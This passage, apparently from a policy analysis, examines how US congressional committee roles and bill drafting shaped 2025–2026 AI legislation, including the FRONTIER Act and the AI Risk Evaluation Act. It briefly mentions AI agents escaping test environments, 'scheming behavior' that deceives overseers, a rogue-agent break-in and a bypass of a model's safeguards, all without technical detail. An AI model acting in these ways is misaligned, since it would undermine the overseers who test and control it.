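Scott changed more than either of them. As chair of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, he released a report on AI's benefits and risks for older people. The committee's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Unveil AI Report* announced a hearing on the same day about deepfakes, chatbots and fraud. In June 2026 he held another hearing, on China's effect on older Americans. The committee's *Chairman Rick Scott Exposes Communist China’s Agenda to Harm Older Americans* mentions counterfeit prescriptions and AI-powered deepfakes aimed at seniors. In both hearings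 the victims were older Americans, the group his committee studies. By September, in the Homeland Security committee, he was talking about the American way of life, but he still blamed the Chinese Communist Party.

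## Chairs, minority members and party leaders

Rick Scott chaired the Aging Committee and chose the subject of its hearings. At the September 2026 hearing on AI agents he was an ordinary member, and Josh Hawley had chosen the subject. Some of the difference between Scott's statements may therefore come from his role rather than the committee. This problem affects many comparisons between committees, because a senator who chairs one committee usually has much less power on the others.

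### What each office rewards

Chairs have reason to describe a danger in terms of their committee's laws, because whether the next bill is referred to them may depend on it. A chair who wants credit for a law also needs a text that the committee will approve. In the Senate, that text usually needs minority votes too, since most bills take 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. When reporters asked Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce, about AI in September 2026, he said the committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

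Minority members cannot schedule a markup, so few people blame them when one does not happen. They can ask for the strongest remedy without considering whether it has the votes to pass, and they can raise a danger that nobody yet knows how to legislate on. Ranking members have mixed incentives because they may want a share in the chair's bill and may hope to be chair after the next election.

Party leaders decide, or try to influence, what reaches the floor, and they want to avoid votes that divide their members. Leaders of the president's party also have to avoid embarrassing the president. When John Thune of South Dakota was in the minority in the previous Congress, he and Amy Klobuchar got an AI bill through the Commerce Committee. By September 2026 he was majority leader and working on a successor bill, but he told reporters he would have to see "if it gets any traction".

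### How Park measured grandstanding

Political scientists call it grandstanding when members make speeches in hearings to send a political message rather than to gather information. Park (2021) argued in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* that members do this most when they have little power to legislate, because a speech is then one of the few things they can offer voters.

The study covers about a million statements by members in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park recruited and trained online workers and kept the 169 who passed a test. The workers read pairs of short passages and chose the more opinionated one. Their instructions defined a passage as grandstanding if the speaker praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. In passages at the other end of the scale, the speaker describes a situation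 objectively or asks for facts or expert opinion.

Workers compared each of 3,000 passages with 20 others, and Park turned their choices into a score for each passage. Park then trained statistical models to predict these scores from the wording and used the models to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 passages not used in training, the correlation between the predicted scores and those based on the workers' choices was about 0.70. Scores for single statements are therefore noisy, but averages over many statements by one member should be more reliable.

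Park estimated the effect of office by comparing the same member across Congresses, and the effect of committees by comparing the same member's statements inside and outside certain committees during the same Congress. The last column of the table divides each difference by 4.34 points, the standard deviation of members' scores around their own averages.

| Comparison | Difference in score (points) | Standard deviations |
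|---|---|---|
| In the minority rather than the majority, when the president and the House majority are from different parties | +0.61 | 0.14 |
| In the minority rather than the majority, when the president and the House majority are from the same party | +1.29 | 0.30 |
| Chairing a full committee | −1.14 | 0.26 |
| Chairing a subcommittee | −1.51 | 0.35 |
| Being a party leader | +1.23 | 0.28 |
| Speaking in one of four powerful committees, such as Appropriations, rather than elsewhere (excluding chairs) | +2.49 | 0.57 |
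| Speaking in a foreign affairs or security committee rather than elsewhere | +2.05 | 0.47 |

The effects of office are all in the direction Park predicted, but they are small. The committee differences are larger, which is some evidence that venue affects how members speak. However, the higher scores came mainly from Foreign Affairs and a select committee on the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, while Armed Services and Intelligence, the two security committees most involved in AI, both scored low. Park suggests that the yearly defense bill keeps Armed Services busy with legislation, and that public transcripts miss most of the Intelligence Committee's important work.

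The estimates can also be added to roughly predict the change for a chair who loses the post when the other party wins both the chamber and the presidency. The 1.29 points for entering the minority and the 1.14 for losing the chair sum to about 2.4 points, a little over half a standard deviation. Most voters would probably not notice a change of that size.

Park calls these results descriptive rather than definitive, and they come only from the House. Losing the majority may matter less to senators, who have six-year terms and more ways to delay legislation. The scores also measure how strongly members push a message, not which danger they choose. A member who accurately warned that a model could help someone make a weapon might score as high as one who called the warning a fraud.

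Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found more grandstanding in hearings on problems than in hearings on solutions or on carrying out a policy. AI hearings so far have mostly been about problems, so they probably contain a good deal of grandstanding. Members may also grandstand for electoral reasons. When they grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, "their vote share tends to increase", Park wrote in an article quoted by Roll Call (2021).

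### Cantwell and Cruz exchange seats

When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Maria Cantwell went from chair of the Commerce Committee to ranking member, and Cruz went from ranking member to chair. The committee kept the same jurisdiction and the same two leaders, which makes this the best available before-and-after test of the chair's effect. But Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in the same month, so Cantwell lost both the chair and a president of her own party, while Cruz gained both.

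In 2024, as chair, Cantwell introduced a bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to write the government's AI safety institute into law and have it develop voluntary standards. In early 2026, as ranking member, she co-sponsored Young's bill to do much the same for the institute's successor at NIST. Her position apparently changed very little after she lost the chair.

Her position changed later that year. In July she objected to letting companies certify their own models. On September 15 she told the Senate that colleagues should "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants", and called for federal standards and independent testing. By October she was proposing continuous testing by the government and outside groups. She was ranking member throughout, so a change of office cannot explain the shift. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*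 (2026) links the shift to rapidly growing safety concerns in the industry. Being in the minority may still have made the shift easier, because she could publish principles and leave the penalties for later negotiation.

Cruz has favored light regulation both as ranking member and as chair. As ranking member he opposed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. As chair he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would give temporary relief from federal rules. In fall 2026 he said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to deal with differing state laws. He may have made the remark about judges because a chair needs Democratic votes, or equally in reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The timing doesn't help separate these explanations, because he made the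 remark after he became chair and after the break-in.

### Hawley and Blumenthal

The Judiciary comparison is less exact because Hawley's subject matter changed along with his role. In 2023 and 2024 he was the ranking member of the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Richard Blumenthal chaired. In 2025 he became chair of a different Judiciary subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism, and held the hearing with bereaved parents there.

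Hawley and Blumenthal were already worried about AI in 2023. At a hearing with Sam Altman that year, Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal said Congress had acted too late on social media and should deal with AI before the dangers became real.

The two senators were still on the same side three years later. In spring 2026, after Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from the public, Hawley said "There needs to be legislation on this", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). In September they were pressing for a vote on their testing bill, though Hawley was gentler about the administration than about the companies. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, that this was good, and that he wanted "a little more process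 around it". As a Republican, he had an obvious reason to present a new law as building on a Republican president's work.

Being chair affected what Blumenthal and Hawley could arrange more clearly than what they proposed. Blumenthal chose the topics of the 2023 hearings, and by 2026 Hawley was choosing them. Each kept proposing much the same remedies whether or not he was chair.

### Events that could explain the changes

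Averaging each senator's statements for 2023–24 and 2025–26 would mix the effects of the change in Senate control with those of several other events. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed many in Washington, so a senator who talked more about China that spring might have done so in either office. Mythos followed in spring 2026, the break-in in July, and a series of warnings from AI company insiders in September.

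A better test would compare the change in Cruz's statements with the change in those of a Commerce Republican who held no leadership post in either period. Both senators would have seen the same events and the same new president. If Cruz's statements changed more, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of becoming chair. The test would still need many statements from each senator, and it would fail if events affected Cruz more for reasons unrelated to becoming chair.

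### Johnson and Jeffries in September 2026

Speaker Mike Johnson and House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries responded in opposite ways to the same news on the same day. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and the other leading companies supported a slowdown.

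The next day Johnson told CNN that he wanted to resist "Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He said Congress was less qualified than the companies to know the technology's details, and that the companies disagreed about safeguards. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he conceded on NBC that he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution". On September 15 he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium would give up the country's lead over China.

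Jeffries said on ABC, "We should take decisive action now so that we can slow down" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). A day later he asked for "decisive congressional action immediately". Johnson described the harm as losing to China and said companies were responsible for safety, while Jeffries described it as a threat to the public and wanted Congress to act.

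Their offices explain part of the difference. Johnson controlled the House schedule, and *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats wanted him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI. To do so, he would have had to find a bill that Republicans could support, while Jeffries could demand an immediate vote without producing a bill. Jeffries pointed to the work of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, but her bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte would preempt some state laws for three years, which some Democrats disliked. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier proposals, and that Democrats seemed ready to wait until they controlled a chamber. Jeffries had already listed bipartisan AI regulation among his priorities in June, according to his office's *Leader Jeffries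 at CNBC CEO Summit* (2026).

Johnson's earlier statements allow a comparison in which his office and party stay the same. In February 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, he set up a bipartisan AI task force. On March 20, 2026, the day the Trump administration released a plan for AI legislation, he said in a joint statement with the majority leader and three committee chairs that "Congress must take action" (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). Four days later he called inaction "unacceptable" but also promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Mike Johnson's office, 2026). In June, Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026) reported that he was "very optimistic" about a Republican framework led by Obernolte.

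By September Trump was calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. Johnson was less dismissive, saying that AI was serious and needed some safety measures. But on September 29, hours before AI executives met Trump at the White House, he said of guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, 2026, *I hope it's voluntary*). After the meeting he praised the companies' voluntary commitments and called consensus in Congress "elusive". He also said that much of Congress's 2024 work on AI was already obsolete, according to his office's release, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

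The president's position seems to explain some of this movement, but the action under discussion had also changed, from giving companies legal certainty in March to slowing them down in September. Johnson could have supported the first and opposed the second without changing his mind.

### Office or party

Among Republicans, office does not reliably predict who wanted binding rules. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and had no leadership post to protect, rejected Trump's "hoax" description but still thought regulation should begin with the industry, much as Johnson did. Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee, wanted legislation, while Cruz, who chaired a full committee, was more cautious.

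Democrats in different offices, including Jeffries, Cantwell, Blumenthal and Trahan, wanted binding rules. All of them were in the minority in 2026, so their agreement could reflect either party or minority status. Blumenthal's record suggests that party matters more, because he wanted the government to license AI developers when he was in the majority. Cantwell's is more ambiguous, because she proposed only voluntary standards as chair. Party seems to matter more than office to whether a lawmaker wants mandatory rules, while office has more effect on whether a lawmaker demands an immediate vote or talks about finding agreement.

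Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and will control both chambers from January 2027, with a Republican still in the White House. Park estimates that majority members grandstand about 1.35 points more when the other party holds the presidency than when their own does, but the margin of error includes zero. If Democratic leaders schedule votes on binding rules as quickly as they wanted Johnson to, it will seem less likely that they took their September position because they were in the minority. Votes on a bill that Trump was certain to veto would be weaker evidence, because Democrats could pass it without having to deal with its effects.

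## How bills are written to reach one committee and not another

Lawmakers who wanted binding AI rules in 2026 proposed very different bills. One has the Department of Energy test new models, another has the Department of Commerce license private inspectors, and a third changes the law on computer hacking. These choices affect which committee receives each bill, because the parliamentarian refers bills according to their text. Sponsors cannot pick a committee directly, but they and their drafters can influence the referral through the bill's wording.

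### Statute, agency and penalty

Suppose a senator wants to require AI developers to report every case in which a model escapes its test environment. If the bill adds this duty to the Homeland Security Act and has the reports go to CISA, it would probably go to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. If it makes failure to report a deceptive practice under the FTC Act, it would probably go to Commerce. A bill that makes concealing an escape a crime would suit Judiciary, and one that makes reporting a condition of defense contracts would suit Armed Services.

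The statute a bill amends is usually the clearest sign of which committee will receive it, at least in the House, where a bill amending a law normally goes to the committee with jurisdiction over that law. Penalties matter less often than the statute or the agency involved. Lawsuits and crimes fall under the Judiciary Committee, but a drafter can attach fines to almost any regulatory program.

Two bills by the same pair of senators show how much these signals can matter. In July 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which, according to Sen. Hawley's office, would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission and create a federal tort (a civil wrong for which people can sue) for misusing personal data. The Senate sent it to Judiciary, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Ten weeks later they introduced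 the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing program, and the Senate sent it to Commerce. Since the sponsors were the same, the difference in referral must come from the bills' contents.

### The clauses of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on July 23, 2026. It covers foundation models (broad models that can do many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

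The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists duties that grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

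The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If the secretary of commerce finds such a risk to be imminent, he or she may suspend work on the model, at first for up to 45 days.

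Several clauses bear on the referral.

| Clause in the FRONTIER Act | House committee it favors |
|---|---|
| The official title and six of the 22 definitions refer to interstate or foreign commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| The secretary of commerce issues emergency orders, and a new under secretary for AI security writes the rules | Energy and Commerce |
| Yearly reports on the verification market go to Energy and Commerce by name | Energy and Commerce |
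| The definition of AI comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Science |
| The attorney general can seek fines, and willfully breaking an emergency order is a crime | Judiciary |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce, and also to Science for the provisions within its jurisdiction. The House did not refer it to Judiciary despite the criminal penalty, apparently because the penalties only enforce rules within another committee's jurisdiction. Obernolte sits on both committees that received the bill, and Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce.

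The references to commerce may have had another purpose. Congress regulates most private business under its constitutional power over interstate commerce, and drafters use the phrase to show courts that a law stays within that power. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses it even where it seems to add little. For example, its definition of development spending covers only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", although the developers must already operate in such commerce. The wording could reflect legal caution or concern about committee referral, and the text does not show which motive mattered.

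A second Obernolte bill would write the government's AI testing center into law. The substitute text published by the House Science Committee (2026) adds a section to the National AI Initiative Act and places the center inside NIST. The committee approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both of Obernolte's bills give work to the Department of Commerce, but the Science Committee handles NIST, while a new office elsewhere in the department can go to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

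The FRONTIER Act would also have the secretary directly appoint the new under secretary who writes the rules. Most officials of that rank need Senate confirmation, but no Senate committee would hold a confirmation hearing for this one.

### Fewer subjects, fewer committees

Sponsors can also keep a bill away from other committees by leaving out subjects those committees oversee. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a much wider draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have renewed the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, a subject for the Homeland Security Committee. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for just one part of that draft.

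A broader bill can be referred to more committees. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, a September 2025 bill listed by Congress Docket, calls for a national AI plan and a temporary moratorium on some state laws. The House referred it to 12 committees, including Armed Services, Financial Services, and Education and Workforce, while the FRONTIER Act went to two.

Narrowing a bill can leave out protections. The June draft protected AI company employees who reported dangers. The summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such protection, although the bill creates a channel for reporting incidents. Protecting employees would probably have brought in the Education and Workforce Committee, but the sponsors may have left this out simply because they wanted a shorter bill, or one that more colleagues could accept. The June draft had already drawn opposition from unions,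 civil liberties groups and a Democratic commission on AI.

One clause would protect the two Commerce committees' position after the bill became law. It would make the secretary of commerce's emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Giving another agency that power later would mean changing a law that the Commerce committees had written.

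### Energy Department testing, under the Commerce Committee

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the testing of advanced AI to the Department of Energy, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part in the program and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

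The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses the term "adverse AI incident" for what the tests should look for. These incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (deceiving the people in charge), and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. An attempt at any of these also counts.

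These definitions are much broader than those in the FRONTIER Act. A model loses control, for example, if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that wrote three paragraphs after a user asked for two. The breadth does less harm here than it would in a law that punished each incident, because the department would use the list to collect data on how likely incidents are, and the fines are for refusing to take part.

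The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, then update it every year. It would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. If referral depended on which department would run the tests, the bill would have gone to Energy and Natural Resources. Judiciary had a smaller claim, since the bill takes its definition of interstate commerce from a section of the criminal code on firearms. The parliamentarian evidently considered the regulation of a technology sold across state lines to be the bill's main subject and the choice of department secondary.

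### Hawley's liability bill for AI agents

Hawley's next major proposal used the criminal code directly. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at about the time of the September 30 hearing on rogue agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

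The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

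The phrase "should have known" would get around the problem of intent that Paul Ohm raised at the hearing, because a prosecutor would not have to show that a developer wanted or even expected a break-in. The standard also seems stricter than the plan Hawley announced the day before the hearing, which Roll Call described as liability for "reckless design". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, while "should have known" can also cover someone who never noticed the risk.

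Hawley does not seem to have been trying to claim the subject for Homeland Security, because his bill mainly amends the hacking law and would ordinarily go to Judiciary. He probably held his hearing for the publicity and the witnesses. His earlier bill with Dick Durbin of Illinois also relied on the courts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when those systems cause harm.

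### Cruz and Cantwell on the same committee

Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act treats federal regulation as the problem. It would create a program, run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to give AI companies temporary relief from federal rules. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

Maria Cantwell is worried about the AI systems themselves. Her October 2026 framework would have NIST set standards for frontier models, including safeguards against loss of control and against agents "escaping secure testing environments". Models that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face closer review, and developers would have to report serious failures.

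A committee aide told Roll Call that the government and outside groups might share the testing, with national security experts examining whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon and outside testers looking for agents that deceive their operators. The aide mentioned both civil and criminal penalties without committing to either, and said the framework could become more than one bill.

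Splitting the framework into separate bills would probably help with referral. It also covers children's use of AI, worker training and protection for critical infrastructure, some of which other Senate committees could claim. A separate bill on NIST standards would fit Commerce well, especially if its penalties were civil. The aide gave a different reason for keeping the details open, which was to leave room for other senators to join.

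### The proposals compared

The table lists only the committees most relevant to each proposal, though most members also sit on others. "House" or "Senate" shows where the proposal began.

| Proposal | Danger named | Who is covered | Agency in charge | Enforcement | Sponsors' committees | Committee of referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data and copyright bill, July 2025 (Senate) | AI training on people's work and data without consent | AI companies | None; courts decide | Lawsuits | Hawley and Blumenthal: Judiciary | Judiciary |
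| SANDBOX Act, September 2025 (Senate) | Federal rules that slow AI | Companies that apply | White House science office | Terms of each exemption | Cruz: Commerce (chair) | Commerce |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 (Senate) | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, harm to liberties and jobs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy | At least $1 million a day; no release without taking part | Hawley and Blumenthal: Judiciary, Homeland Security | Commerce |
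| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (House) | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Obernolte: Energy and Commerce, Science; Trahan: Energy and Commerce | Energy and Commerce; also Science |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, fall 2026 (Senate) | Hacking by AI agents | Operators and developers of agents | Justice, with state attorneys general | Criminal and civil liability | Hawley: Judiciary, Homeland Security; Murphy: neither | Judiciary expected, from the statute it amends |
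| Cantwell framework, October 2026 (Senate) | Loss of control, escape from testing, unsafe self-improvement | Frontier developers | NIST | Undecided | Cantwell: Commerce (ranking member) | None; no bill text yet |

The fines differ more than they appear to. The Energy Department bill would set a minimum fine of $30 million for a violation lasting 30 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, $30 million would be the maximum for each violation, and a judge could order far less. Breaking an emergency order for 30 days could bring a fine of up to $300 million.

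### Whether agency and danger follow the sponsor's committee

In five of these six proposals, all but the Energy Department bill, a lead sponsor sits on a committee that oversees the agency in charge or the law that courts would apply. Some of these matches would appear by chance. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists 28 members on the Senate Commerce Committee. If two senators chosen at random wrote an AI bill, the chance that at least one sat on Commerce would be about 48 percent. Members also sit on several committees, which makes a match more likely.

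The proposals are not a random sample either, since their sponsors' influential seats are part of why they attracted attention. A larger test would record the agency named in each AI bill of this Congress, calculate how often a sponsor sits on the committee overseeing that agency, and compare that rate with the rate for randomly chosen members of the same chamber and party.

The danger that legislators name follows committee lines much less closely. Cruz and Cantwell lead the same committee, but Cruz wants relief from rules and Cantwell worries about models escaping control. The Energy Department bill, the FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's framework all address loss of control, although their sponsors come from different committees. Hawley and Blumenthal included loss of control in their bill in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so legislators did not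 need a security incident to raise it.

Some items on the Energy Department bill's list overlap with the sponsors' committee work. Competition and civil liberties are Judiciary subjects, and critical infrastructure belongs to Homeland Security. But both senators have cared about AI's wider effects for years, and legislators on any committee can worry about jobs. On this limited evidence, a sponsor's committee seems to affect the choice of agency and remedy more than the choice of danger.

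### Bills that break the pattern

Two House bills written after the Hugging Face breach gave the work to agencies that their lead sponsors don't oversee. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have NIST publish standards and guidelines on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither man sits on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. NIST may have appealed to them because it mostly writes guidance, which is easier for members of both parties to support than a new regulator.

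The AI Kill Switch Act is much more forceful. Sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, though neither sponsor sits on the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Lieu's office, the bill generally covers systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for violating an order.

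The Next Web reported that in June researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down access to it and another model. The sponsors thought this was an awkward use of that law and wanted to fix a gap in the law. They could have given Commerce a better law, but chose a different department.

The Next Web questioned whether people should trust a Homeland Security department run by the Trump administration with a shutdown switch. Lieu was offering a large power to an administration of the other party, so distrust cannot easily explain his choice. His need for a Republican partner might explain it better, since Moran could more comfortably support a shutdown power held by a Republican president's appointees. Moran also presented the bill as good for industry. If both this bill and the FRONTIER Act passed as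 written, two departments could each claim the power to stop a dangerous model, although the FRONTIER Act would reserve it to one.

Hawley's long-standing fear that industry captures its regulators is a better explanation for his choice, since the Department of Energy has fewer ties to AI companies than the Department of Commerce. The choice is also practical, because the bill calls for classified testing and the Department of Energy already does classified work on nuclear weapons. Even Cantwell's aide, whose framework relies on NIST, thought tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise.

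The choice left Hawley and Blumenthal without a supporter on the committee that received their bill until March 2026, when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a Commerce subcommittee, became a cosponsor. According to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), the bill might then have had enough influence behind it for the committee to consider it, but industry opposition could still stop it. In September the two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote, which suggests that one cosponsor on the committee had not been enough. Blackburn was still the only one of the committee's 28 members on Legisletter's list of cosponsors.

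Some proposals do not fit any existing committee. In June, Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a fund through which the federal government would take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. He compared it to Norway's and Alaska's funds, and imagined the president naming people to company boards with the Senate's approval. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Trump had shown interest in a similar idea. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, later proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit such systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No committee oversees such a department yet. In the Senate, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles the organization of the executive branch, so a bill mainly about the department could go there, while one mainly about the ban might go to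 Commerce.

Drafting a bill to reach a particular committee also cannot make the chair act on it. In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, and not to Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act was referred to Guthrie's committee in July, and LegiScan lists no action on it since. All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can change the agency, the statute or the penalties before reintroducing them, but the House parliamentarian will then have the July 2026 referral as a precedent.

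## Whether divided jurisdiction makes policy on frontier AI risk incoherent

Congress has so far written too few rules on frontier risk for many of them to conflict. Critics of divided jurisdiction often have in mind conflicts like the one between the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give similar shutdown powers to different departments, but neither bill is law.

### Four kinds of incoherence

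A gap is a danger that no rule covers, perhaps because each committee assumes the subject belongs to another. An overlap exists when two agencies have the same duty, for example because two committees each gave it to the agency that committee oversees. A contradiction exists when obeying one rule means breaking another. A delay occurs when lawmakers are trying to close a gap but take so long that the danger grows or changes.

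Bills can create an overlap or a contradiction only if they pass. Finding any of the four kinds of incoherence does not show that divided jurisdiction caused it, because a single AI committee might have left the same gap or taken just as long. The table applies the four kinds to five matters.

| Matter | In force | Proposed | Committees | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | June 2026 executive order on cyber testing and early government access; no federal statute requires tests | Energy Department testing; private evaluators under the Commerce Department; NIST standards | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Gap; overlap if several bills pass |
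| Incident reporting | California law; a New York law takes effect in January 2027 | Federal reports to the Commerce Department; separate reports from defense contractors | Both Commerce committees; Armed Services | Federal gap; possible overlap |
| Liability | State negligence law; federal hacking law; FTC powers over unfair practices | Liability for hacking by agents; product liability; a federal "duty of care" | Judiciary; Senate Commerce | Gap where nobody intended harm; possible contradiction |
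| Chip exports | Export Control Reform Act and Commerce Department licensing rules | Three bills intended for the defense authorization | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs; Armed Services | Delay |
| State preemption | No general federal override of state AI laws; a 2025 executive order against them | Three-year override in the FRONTIER Act; override in a Senate draft | Both Commerce committees; House Judiciary has held hearings | Delay |

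Officials have partly filled the gap on testing with powers meant for other purposes, such as the export law that the Department of Commerce used against Anthropic's Fable 5. A single committee might have written a proper testing law sooner, but it would still have had to choose who runs the tests. At an event in Washington on September 15, Trahan said her bill would keep AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus", Roll Call reported. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to run the tests, partly because it can do classified work. This disagreement over secrecy would probably come up inside a single committee too.

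The states are ahead of Congress on incident reporting. California's 2025 law on frontier models, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

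If Congress passed several of its proposals, the gap could turn into an overlap. A developer with a Pentagon contract might have to report the same escaped agent to both the defense secretary and the commerce secretary, perhaps using different definitions of an incident. This would be a nuisance, but it would be easier to fix than a missing report, because agencies could solve much of the problem by agreeing on one form.

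Divided jurisdiction could do the most harm on liability. Judiciary members want to make it easier to sue AI companies, while the Commerce committees have the main bills that would override state law, the basis for most such lawsuits now. If both efforts succeeded, a plaintiff could gain a federal claim but lose a state one, depending on the wording of the override. A regulator could also accept a company's precautions that a jury later found careless. Carmakers already face both federal standards and lawsuits, so the combination is not contradictory in itself.

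Supporters of preemption have tried several routes. In late 2025 a coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, tried to put it in the defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Insurance Journal's version of the story (2025) adds that some proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, and that the industry lobbied hardest against rules in New York and California.

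Trump then turned to an executive order. Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, read this as a message that he would make policy if Congress did not. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said, "I'd rather see Congress sort this out". The order, which Trump signed that week, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but could not repeal them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state laws.

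Committee boundaries explain little of this history. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed in a vote of the whole Senate, where committee assignments have no formal effect on a senator's vote.

### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

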